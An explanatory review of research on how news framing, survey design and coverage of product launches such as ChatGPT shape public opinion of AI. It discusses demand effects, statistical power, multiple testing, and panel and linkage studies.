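Participants who have just read a negative article about AI may give negative answers because they guess that the researchers expect them. Such demand effects would make framing seem to influence attitudes more than it does.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated well-known experiments, including one on news framing. In it, everyone read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before the experiments began, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what result they expected.

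Those participants were more likely to identify the hypothesis afterwards, but the texts did not affect them more. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company.

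Participants may have paid too little attention to adjust their answers to the researchers' hypothesis. Many could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. A 2019 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention*, raises this explanation for the missing demand effects. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because people who overlook the researchers' aims may also skim the article, which would make the measured effect of a frame too small.

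Mummolo and Peterson calculate that, on pessimistic assumptions, demand could inflate an effect by 2% to 3% of the scale. That would matter little for the Georgia State articles, where the gap between positive and negative versions was 15% to 20% of the scale, but it could account for about half of the 4.5% gap that Bingaman and colleagues found between their one-sentence frames.

A more recent review of evidence from economics, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Researchers who are still worried can use a technique from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017). They deliberately push some participants towards higher answers and others towards lower ones, then take the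 two results as limits for what people would have answered without any pressure.

Studies that ask people the same questions before and after a message are more prone to bias, because participants can easily see that the researchers are looking for a change. Kestin and Soares used this design at their Harvard event, where the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a change of two or three people out of 89.

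### Which argument changed readers' minds?

Each Georgia State article combined several arguments. This does not bias the estimate of the whole article's effect, but readers could be misled if they attribute that effect to one argument. For example, the passage on medical errors may have had the entire effect and the passage on schools none.

The usual remedy is to include or leave out each argument at random. Five arguments can make 32 different articles. If 3,200 people each read one article, about 1,600 will read the argument about jobs, and comparing them with the rest gives the effect of that argument. The same comparison can be made for each of the other four arguments, so the design needs fewer people than five separate experiments.

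Researchers can separate the source from the content in the same way. In one of the experiments that Mummolo and Peterson repeated, participants chose between news items whose headlines and outlets varied independently. A similar design could show whether Brewer and colleagues' participants reacted to the tweets about AI art or to the people who posted them.

### Removing hasty readers from only some groups

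The Georgia State researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds reading their assigned article, but this could not remove anyone from the control group, which had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the three groups started out the same size, the rule would have removed about 36% of the people assigned an article.

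Losing hasty people from only the article groups can distort the results if those people think differently about AI. Suppose each group starts with 600 careful people, who rate AI at 4.0 on average, and 400 hasty people, who rate it at 4.5. The control group keeps all 1,000 and averages 4.2. The two article groups lose their hasty members, so they would average 4.0 even if the articles had no effect, and both articles would appear to lower opinion of AI by 0.2 points.

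Now suppose that the two articles are equally powerful and move careful readers by 0.6 points in opposite directions:

| Article | True effect | Average after reading | Measured difference from the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +0.6 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| Negative | −0.6 | 3.4 | −0.8 |

The differences in the last column are those the Georgia State researchers found for beliefs about AI's impact, so unequal exclusion could explain why the negative article seemed to have twice the effect of the positive one. Given the actual group sizes, and assuming equal numbers were assigned to each group, hasty people would have to rate AI about 0.56 points higher than careful ones. That difference is possible on a seven-point scale, but it is not trivial.

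Age could produce a difference in that direction. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 73% of American voters aged 65 or older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. If younger people are more likely to skim, the 30-second rule would leave a more worried group of readers. But people who skim could also be more hostile to AI than careful readers, in which case the rule would have made the imbalance look smaller than it was.

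The difference between readers of the two articles is more trustworthy than the difference between either group and the control group, because the exclusion rule applied to both groups of readers and removed similar numbers from each. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the control group an unrelated article of the same length and applying the same time limit. They can also test everyone's attention before assigning the articles and exclude people based only on that test.

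### How many people does an experiment need?

Small experiments often miss small effects. The number of people needed depends partly on how much two groups would differ by chance. If each group has *n* people, the typical chance difference between their averages (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error.

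Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance will push the measured effect above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the experiment has a 50% chance of success. This chance is known as its power. To reach the usual target of 80%, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d²

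To detect a standardised effect of 0.1, researchers therefore need about 1,570 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Standardised effect | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 (roughly the gap in support between readers of the two Georgia State articles) | 63 |
| 0.17 (the gap between Bingaman and colleagues' sentences) | 543 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |

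Few experiments on AI are large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With about 225 people per text, the FrameWorks Institute could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 or more. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment, with 4,800 people in four groups, could detect effects of about 0.11. Effects are even harder to detect when people can choose what to read. In the invented example, the group that could choose differed from the recipe group by 0.04 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, researchers would need about 22,000 people in each group to detect that difference.

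Small experiments can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and each group has 100 people, only measured effects of about 0.28 or more count as significant. Such an experiment will produce a significant result about one time in ten, and that result will overstate the true effect by a factor of at least 2.8. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, readers will think frames are more powerful than they are.

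### Testing many outcomes

Researchers who test enough outcomes will probably find an effect even if none exists. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the measured one if the text had no effect, and most researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers run 20 independent tests and there are no real effects, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05.

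The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) used it when comparing the emotional words in different topics across 1,466 news articles. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank.

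Here is how the two methods would change the results of an invented experiment with five outcomes:

| Outcome | Original p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Support for AI | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Fear of job losses | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| Support for regulation | 0.041 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Plans to use AI | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 |

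Four results are significant before correction, three after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and one after the Bonferroni correction. Preregistration helps because researchers who have published their list of tests can't run 20 and report only five.

Correcting for multiple tests also makes real effects harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for five outcomes, researchers would need about 2,340 people per group instead of 1,570 to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A strict correction is therefore less cautious when researchers argue that an effect does not exist, as Hoes and Gilardi do about distraction, because it makes their claim easier to defend.

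### Survey questions also frame AI

A survey question can influence the opinion it measures. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters about building a data centre in their area. 57% chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards.

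This could happen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes safeguards best, a ban second and an unregulated data centre least would choose the ban in the first question and the safeguards in the second. A campaigner could then truthfully report either that most voters want to ban unregulated local data centres or that more voters prefer safeguards to a ban.

Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the same poll. Support was highest when voters chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The institute described the standards as measures to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the alternative as leaving all responsibility to users. The first description probably raised support for the standards by making voters think of harm that can't be undone.

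In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how researchers frame questions, whom they ask and when. Comparing levels of support between surveys is therefore risky.

Comparisons within an experiment are safer because every group answers the same questions. But a question that mentions bioweapons also reminds the control group of the dangers, which could make a frightening article appear to have less effect than it did. Researchers can check for this by randomly varying the question's wording between participants and seeing whether the article's effect changes.

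### How long do the effects last?

The best general estimate of how much of an effect lasts comes from Coppock (2017), *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*. Coppock ran 18 survey experiments, most of them repeats of other researchers' work, and questioned the participants again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained.

How long the effects lasted varied widely with the kind of text. Before analysing persistence by type, Coppock sorted the experiments by how long their effects should last. Texts that mainly brought existing thoughts to mind kept 18% of their effect, those that supplied new information kept 58%, and those in between kept 34%. This fits the weighted-sum model of attitudes if changes in weights fade sooner than newly added considerations. The sorting required judgement, though, and Coppock writes that other scholars might classify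 some of the texts differently.

Individual experiments vary much more than these averages suggest. Coppock cites four earlier ones on news and political frames:

| Opinion measured | Effect at first | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political cynicism, after news about enlarging the EU | 0.44 points out of 5 | 0.02 after one week |
| Support for a bill, after a frame about special interests | 0.71 points out of 7 | 0.41 after ten days |
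| Support for regulating pig farms | 24.1 percentage points | 25.2 after three weeks |
| Support for Bulgaria and Romania joining the EU | 1.1 points out of 7 | 0.81 after two weeks |

An effect that survives the first few days may last much longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) report in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that opinion articles shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. In Coppock's analysis of an op-ed experiment, 52% of the effect remained after ten days and 50% after thirty. This persistence also counts against demand effects, since participants have less reason to please the researchers a month after reading the article.

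Of the experiments on other subjects, one about large technology companies is especially close to AI. In July 2021, American researchers showed some people an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up these companies, and others a cooking clip. Afterwards, the first group wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies, from a list of nine, than the second. About a week later, the difference had fallen by just over half, to 0.23, but only 54% of the participants answered this second survey. A Fox News clip against break-ups also had an effect at first, but it was no longer statistically significant a week later.

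Opposing stories can shorten the effect of news coverage. The systematic review *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) found that most studies report effects lasting beyond the first reading, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. In several experiments, people's opinions mostly followed the frame they had read last. The order mattered less when people saw the two frames within a day of each other.

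Repetition helps an effect last but does not necessarily make it larger. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people read one or three persuasive messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained after one message and 83% after three. But in absolute terms, three messages were no more persuasive than one. After eight weeks the advantage in durability had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

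It is very hard to test whether repeated news stories add up to a larger effect. In the marijuana experiment, researchers calculated that they would need at least 12,146 people to distinguish the effect of two Fox News articles from the effect of one, even if the second article had as much effect as the first. Readers may see dozens of stories about AI in a month, so this is a serious gap in what experiments can show.

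Even strong effects fade over several months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people five to ten months after they had discussed a subject with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI's effect was still detectable but much smaller, and the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. The effects of a news article may fade sooner, because an article cannot answer a reader's own objections as a conversation can.

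No framing experiment on AI appears to have included a follow-up survey days or weeks later. If Coppock's rates applied, the gap in support between readers of the two Georgia State articles would shrink from 15% of the scale to between 3% and 9% in about ten days. The gap between readers of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences would shrink from 4.5% to between 1% and 3%. The articles contained more information than the sentences, so their effects should last longer. But AI is in the news almost every day, and readers of either article would probably soon see a story that portrays AI in the opposite way.

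## Does the news people choose for themselves change their view of AI?

The news people choose may change their view of AI slightly, but nobody has yet measured the effect cleanly. In surveys, people who follow science or technology news view AI slightly more favorably than other people do. Dutch researchers matched newspaper readers to the articles in their newspapers and found that people who read more learned of ChatGPT sooner, but they could not detect any effect of the articles' tone on readers' opinions of it.

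### Enthusiasts seek out technology news

Surveys of news habits cover the articles people choose for themselves over weeks or months. But someone who already likes AI is more likely to open a story about it, and may keep liking AI whatever the story contains.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts, who rate AI at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other 700 rate it at 4.0. Technology news attracts 60% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others, and it changes nobody's mind.

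| | Enthusiasts | Others | Average rating of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow technology news | 180 | 140 | 4.84 |
| Don't follow it | 120 | 560 | 4.26 |

A researcher who surveyed these people would find that followers of technology news rate AI 0.58 points higher, even though the news had no effect on their views. Conversely, if people who already fear for their jobs read more about AI, the news will seem to have caused their fear.

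Researchers try to solve this with statistical adjustment, which amounts to comparing people of the same age, education, politics and so on. The adjustment only removes differences they measured, so if they didn't ask about enthusiasm for technology, its effect stays in the result.

### Surveys at a single point in time

The largest survey of this kind found a very small association. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, which the Pew Research Center conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Of those who gave a clear answer, 65% said AI had mostly been good for society.

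People who saw, heard or read science news more often were slightly more likely to give that answer. Each step up a four-step scale from "never" to "often" multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 1.09. That is roughly the difference between 61% among people who never saw science news and 67% among people who often did, if they were otherwise alike. Countries differed far more, from 43% in France to 85% in India. When Rice and Wu analysed each economy separately, the association with science news was statistically significant only in Australia, South Korea and Sweden.

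Even this small figure could be too high or too low. Rice and Wu did not measure enthusiasm for technology, so part of the association may exist because enthusiasts both follow more science news and view AI more favorably. On the other hand, they adjusted for whether people thought science was good for society. If science news improves people's opinion of science, and that improves their opinion of AI, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

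The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed and were about science news in general. Later surveys covered AI news directly. *When Trust in AI Mediates* (Nah, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,252 people. According to Biały and colleagues, those who used more AI news had both more trust in AI and more fear of it. This would make sense if AI news contains both promises and threats, and heavy readers get more of each. If news does increase both trust and fear, a researcher who asked only whether people were for or against AI might find no association with news, because the two effects could cancel out.

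Readers of AI news may also want more regulation. *When citizens support AI policies* (Liu, Makady and colleagues, 2024), also based on a survey of 1,252 people, reports that people who follow AI news discuss AI more, those who discuss it understand it better, and those who understand it better are more supportive of AI policies and regulation. A survey at one point in time cannot confirm the order of those steps, because people who already want AI regulated may read about it and discuss it for that reason.

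A national average can also hide differences between groups. *In AI We Trust* (2025), based on a representative survey of American adults, reports that the link between the media people use and their trust in those who manage AI differs between liberals and conservatives. This might be because the two groups use different outlets or react differently to the same news.

### The same people six months later

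A panel survey is stronger evidence because researchers can compare people who started with the same opinion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) recontacted the 1,936 Americans who had read one-sentence frames in Bingaman and colleagues' March 2020 experiment. In late September and early October, 1,205 of them answered again.

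In March, respondents said how often they read, watched or listened to news about technology. In both surveys, they also answered the questions used in the experiment to score support for AI from 0 to 4. Brewer and colleagues then tested whether news habits in March predicted support in the autumn among people who had the same score in March and were similar in politics, religion, education and other respects.

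People who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable towards AI than people who followed it less than a few times a month. That difference is 7.5% of the scale's length, compared with 4.5% for the difference between the one-sentence frames.

Brewer and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of coverage. They coded 114 stories about AI that American newspapers and television channels ran between the two surveys, and found the social progress frame in 55% and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. Under what framing researchers call the loudness hypothesis, opinion tends to follow whichever of two competing frames appears more often. People who saw more technology news would therefore have moved towards the positive frame.

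However, enthusiasm could produce the same result, because a single survey measures it imperfectly. Two people might both score 2.5 in March. One is a technology fan who usually scores 3 but answered on a bad day. The other usually scores 2 but answered on a good day. By September both are back to their usual scores, one point apart, although neither has changed their mind. Since fans follow more technology news, news habits would seem to predict a change in opinion.

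A further analysis also hints at a role for prior interest. Following technology news was associated with later support for AI only among people who watched science fiction or talked about technology more than rarely. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news makes friendly robots on screen seem plausible and murderous ones exaggerated, and gives people good things to say about AI in conversation. A simpler possibility is that people who read, talk and watch films about technology are enthusiasts. But that doesn't explain everything either, because science-fiction fans who regularly talked about technology had much lower support for AI than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). These combinations of habits also explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support, so they are weak evidence.

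When people in the March survey were also asked for the first thing they thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", 13% mentioned a danger that fits the Pandora's box frame, such as machines taking over, and 9% mentioned a benefit that fits the social progress frame. Danger came to mind more often even though journalists wrote more about progress. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, most often a menacing example. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention benefits and also more likely to mention dangers, which resembles the combination of trust and fear in the later survey by Nah and colleagues.

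Brewer and colleagues could also have used this panel to test whether the one-sentence frames still influenced people after six months, but they do not report that comparison. Only about 300 people remained in each frame's group, so they would probably have missed even an effect as large as the original one.

### The moral panic hypothesis

Technology news is a broad category, and Brewer and colleagues did not know which stories their respondents had seen. A Dutch team came closer to knowing this by measuring the coverage in the outlets each respondent used. The team was testing an old idea about how the press treats new inventions.

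Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a short period of intense, mostly negative debate in which people come to see something as a much larger threat than it is. They first applied it to crime and migration, among other subjects, and later to media technologies such as the social network Myspace. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a cycle that repeats with each new technology. The public becomes concerned, and politicians ask scientists to investigate. The scientists start from scratch instead of building on research into earlier technologies, and before long another technology raises new concerns.

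Most accounts of moral panics treat the news media as a driving force, but few researchers have checked whether people who see more alarming coverage become more alarmed. In a preregistered study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested this on ChatGPT during 2023. They expected a panic to begin in two steps. First, journalists would write more and more about ChatGPT, and people who read more news would hear of it sooner. Then the coverage would become more negative and describe a larger effect on society, and readers' views would change in the same way.

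The researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023 in Dutch newspapers and on news websites, including *De Telegraaf*, *de Volkskrant*, NOS.nl and NU.nl. Software translated each sentence containing "ChatGPT" into English, and a language model classified it as positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT. On a test set of 100 sentences, the model's labels matched a human coder's fairly well. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so an article with two positive sentences, one neutral and one negative scores +0.25.

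The opinion data came from a panel survey of Dutch adults. The first wave asked how many days a week people used each outlet. Four later waves, between January and October 2023, asked whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had also rated, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), how it would change society, and how large its effect would be.

The researchers found no panic. The number of articles rose at first and then gradually fell. Their overall tone stayed about the same, though negative sentences became rarer and neutral ones more common. After accounting for respondents' earlier answers, the researchers found that views of ChatGPT's effect on society became slightly more positive over the later waves, and that people expected the effect to be slightly smaller. Still, the average Dutch answer about whether ChatGPT would make society better was between 3.3 and 3.6 in every wave, a little on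 the negative side of the midpoint.

Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of panic. Journalists may have learned to write about new technology less dramatically, and politicians may now intervene earlier. Earlier panics often concerned children, few of whom may have been using ChatGPT in 2023, so a panic could still follow once ChatGPT's effects on children became clearer. Because no panic occurred in this period, the study can't show whether the press would fuel one.

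### Matching readers to their newspapers

It can still show whether ordinary coverage influenced readers. Dubèl and colleagues used linkage analysis, a method that joins each respondent's reported news diet to the measured content of those outlets. They needed one number for how much coverage of ChatGPT a person had probably encountered and another for its tone:

amount = ln [ sum over outlets of (days used per week × number of articles) ]

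tone exposure = sum over outlets of (days used per week × number of articles × average tone)

They counted articles from the four weeks before each survey wave, so that the coverage came before the answers. The "ln" is the natural logarithm, which stops a few very heavy readers from dominating the results.

Take an invented reader who buys one newspaper six days a week and another at the weekend:

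| Newspaper | Days per week | Articles on ChatGPT | Average tone | Contribution to tone exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 10 | +0.2 | 6 × 10 × 0.2 = +12 |
| B | 2 | 20 | −0.2 | 2 × 20 × −0.2 = −8 |
| Both | | | | +4 |

Her amount is ln(6 × 10 + 2 × 20), or ln(100), which is about 4.6. Her tone exposure is +4, so the news she reads is slightly favourable to ChatGPT. These numbers are only useful for comparing readers, so the 100 doesn't mean that she read 100 articles.

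If she read newspaper B on three days instead of two, her tone exposure would be 0, the same as for someone who never reads a newspaper. For their main test of tone, Dubèl and colleagues therefore entered exposure to positive, neutral and negative coverage as three separate numbers instead of a single balance.

People exposed to more coverage were more likely to learn of ChatGPT. The share of respondents who had heard of it rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn of it by the next survey, against 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). The model adjusts for age, gender, education, digital skills, optimism about technology, and use of television news and three social media platforms.

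News reading probably helped people learn about ChatGPT, but the size of the effect is uncertain. More than half of the respondents already knew of it in the first of these surveys, and some may have heard of it in December 2022, before the articles in the calculation appeared. People who read several newspapers may also be more likely to hear about new things in other ways.

The tone of the coverage, however, was not clearly linked to people's views. Among the 843 people whose views the researchers could track, one standard deviation more positive coverage went with views that were 0.04 standard deviations more favourable, and one standard deviation more negative coverage with views that were 0.01 less favourable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

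Dubèl and colleagues also found no sign that coverage presenting ChatGPT as powerful made readers expect it to have a larger effect on society. That test was cruder because they had no established way to measure how powerful an article makes a technology seem. They used the strength of the article's tone, whether positive or negative, and its proportions of "strong" and "weak" words from a dictionary. An article that describes an enormous change in ordinary words could therefore score low.

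### Why the experiments found larger effects

Months of newspaper reading had no detectable effect, while a single article did in some experiments. One reason may be that newspapers differ much less from each other in tone than experimental texts do. In the Georgia State experiment, readers of the two one-sided articles differed by 1.2 points in their expectations of AI. Suppose those articles have tones of +1 and −1, and two real newspapers have average tones of +0.1 and −0.1. The difference between the newspapers is then a tenth as large, so if opinion changes in proportion to tone, their readers should differ by only about 0.12 points.

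Most people also see a mix of positive and negative stories about AI, even if they read just one newspaper. It might print a story on Monday about a teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT and one on Thursday about students who cheat with it. In the German experiment on a medical chatbot, a paragraph of praise canceled the effect of a paragraph of warnings, and something similar may happen over a week of ordinary reading.

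A linkage analysis also detects only differences between readers. If the general mood of coverage had reached everyone, partly through friends and colleagues, and made them all half a point more negative about ChatGPT, heavy and light readers would have changed equally, and the researchers would have found no effect of the news.

Dubèl and colleagues had only a rough measure of reading. They asked about it once, in the first wave, and people often misremember how often they use a website. Even an accurate answer would not show which articles they opened. Someone who reads *de Volkskrant* every day may skip everything about technology. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is. In the simplest case, if half of the variation in reported reading is error, the estimated effect of each extra article will be half its true size. The language model's mistakes about tone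 would shrink the estimate further.

The researchers adjusted for how often respondents watched television news and used YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, but they did not analyse what those programmes and posts contained, so they missed much of what people saw about ChatGPT. A respondent whose newspaper was cautious about ChatGPT could have watched many videos praising it. People could also try the chatbot and form an opinion without reading anything about it.

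The study may also have missed effects that occurred earlier. To rule out that people had chosen newspapers that shared their views, Dubèl and colleagues controlled for each person's answer in the previous survey wave. They therefore measured only what the latest coverage had added. If a newspaper had already persuaded its readers in January and kept the same tone for the rest of the year, most of its influence would be reflected in their earlier answers and would not be measured.

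Finally, 843 people is a small sample for detecting an effect this small. The published margins of error suggest that a standard deviation of extra positive coverage could have improved opinion by up to about 0.1 standard deviations. The gap between people who got a lot of positive coverage and people who got little could then be 0.2, slightly more than the 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues measured between their two sentences. The Dutch result therefore makes a large effect of tone unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one as large as the smaller effects found in experiments.

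Dubèl and colleagues also consider the possibility that audiences don't adopt journalists' opinions of a technology. One piece of evidence for this is that the same reports of newspaper reading were accurate enough to predict who learned of ChatGPT. But learning that something exists is easier to detect than a change in opinion, because one article of any tone is enough for someone to learn of it, whereas a change in opinion may depend on which articles they read and whether they found them convincing.

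The positive result from the American panel barely conflicts with the Dutch result. Brewer and colleagues compared people who seek out technology news with people who don't, and following such news is a sign of enthusiasm. The Dutch researchers asked about newspapers that people read for many reasons, and they adjusted for optimism about technology. Their comparison was therefore less vulnerable to self-selection, which suggests that at least part of the American association reflects who follows technology news. The two studies also differ in country, year and subject, so comparing them doesn't show how large that part is.

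Dubèl and colleagues recommend combining surveys with tracking data that record which articles participants open. Researchers would then not have to rely on people's memory of what they read, but enthusiasts would still choose to click on more stories about AI. To deal with both problems, researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of their participants a free subscription to a newspaper with unusually critical coverage of AI, track what everyone reads, and compare the opinions of everyone who received the offer with those of everyone who did not.

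## What do product launches do to coverage and to opinion?

A big product launch brings a surge of news about AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in Switzerland, Denmark and the United States also became warier of AI in some respects. The news may have contributed, but nobody has shown how much, because a launch also changes what people use. In experiments, people who use a chatbot tend to become more favourable towards AI, so use alone probably doesn't explain the wariness.

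ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Twitter posts about it, describes the release as a product launch, a public test and a media spectacle. Microsoft then built the technology into products that many people already used. News coverage, use and the technology therefore all changed within the same few months.

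### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examines 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The number of headlines rose about fivefold, from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but by a smaller margin after the launch.

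The researchers didn't think that software could reliably tell a positive headline from a negative one, so they also built an index of "AI anxiety", the portrayal of AI as something alien that acts by itself and that people can't understand. They checked each headline for nine features. For example, a headline scored higher if AI was the one acting or did something human, or if the writer mentioned a danger, used the future tense or named no real people or places. They then reduced the nine scores to a single number from 0 to 10 using principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines features that tend to occur together.

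After the launch, the average score rose by 10.6%. It rose by 61.4% in the five regional newspapers but fell by 6.8% in the five national ones.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse news about AI, as two invented headlines show:

> ChatGPT will plan your next holiday

> Leeds hospital drops AI scanner after 12 missed tumours

The first has several of the features. AI is the subject, it does something human, the verb is in the future tense, and the writer addresses the reader. The second has few of them, although it is much worse news. The nine features are also only loosely related, with a reliability coefficient of 0.59. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 before they treat several measures as one.

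Part of the regional increase probably comes from a change in which newspapers were writing about AI. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional newspaper, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten. It published 79 AI headlines before the launch, about three quarters of the regional total, judging by the growth rates that Sanguinetti and Palomo report. Its share fell to about a third afterwards. Even if no newspaper had changed its style, the regional average would have risen as others began to cover AI. This would explain why the group's 61% increase is larger than the increases they discuss for four of its members, which range from 16% at the *Manchester Evening News* to 59% at *La Voz*.

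Bucchi and colleagues describe a change in the opposite direction in Chile, "from concern to optimism". They took articles with AI in the headline from six news sites, published from 2000 to October 2024, and divided them at 1 January 2023. They used software to sort the articles in each period into topics by vocabulary, then used a word list to measure eight emotions in the three largest topics of each period.

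| Size of topic | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | AI in art, fashion and human evolution: more joy, less fear | Doubts about generative AI, and bans on it: more sadness and anger, less joy |
| Second | Laws against AI's risks: more fear, but also more trust | Faster medical research: more joy |
| Third | AI replacing workers: more fear and trust, less joy | Progress without mention of risks: more trust, less anger |

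The table only partly supports a shift to optimism. Two fearful topics, on laws and jobs, gave way to two cheerful ones, on medicine and progress, but the largest topic went from joyful to sad and angry. The table's "more" and "less" compare each topic with the others in its own period, so they can't show whether coverage as a whole became more positive. Word lists also tend to score writing about illness as negative. This one found a good deal of anger and disgust in the articles on medical research, which Bucchi and colleagues attribute to the diseases the journalists mentioned.

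The Chilean results may therefore conflict less with the European and American ones than they seem to. Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. Sanguinetti and Palomo's data end in May 2023, when the chatbot was still a novelty, and their index had already started to fall in March. The Chilean articles cover another 17 months, which gave journalists time to report on hospitals and universities that were using AI. Chile's government was also promoting AI through a national policy, a research centre and scholarships.

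Findings also depend on which articles researchers select. Bucchi and colleagues note that earlier researchers, who searched four Chilean outlets with broader terms, found no significant change in topics between 2008 and 2023.

### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on the general public comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing prisoners. The table shows the average across all seven.

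| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The share of negative answers rose from 47% to 52%. The share of people who wanted only humans to make such decisions, without even advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%, the largest change for any single answer.

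Women became less accepting of AI in five of the seven decisions, while men became less accepting only in decisions on loans. The views of people with university degrees hardly changed, but people with less education became more critical.

Researchers in Denmark asked the same 5,899 adults in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in health care outweigh the risks. The share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Because the same people answered both times, the change can't be due to a different mix of respondents. The participants were not typical Danes, since about half had diabetes and their average age was around 65.

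The American evidence is weaker. The sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena surveyed nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023 about artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. According to *What does the American public really think of AI?*, a release from their university, people in 2023 were more convinced that such a system is possible and more opposed to giving it the same rights as humans. Their views on whether it should be built did not clearly change.

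However, Google closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena had used in 2021, so they recruited the second sample through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. Prolific users may know more about technology than the average American, and some or all of the change could come from the new platform.

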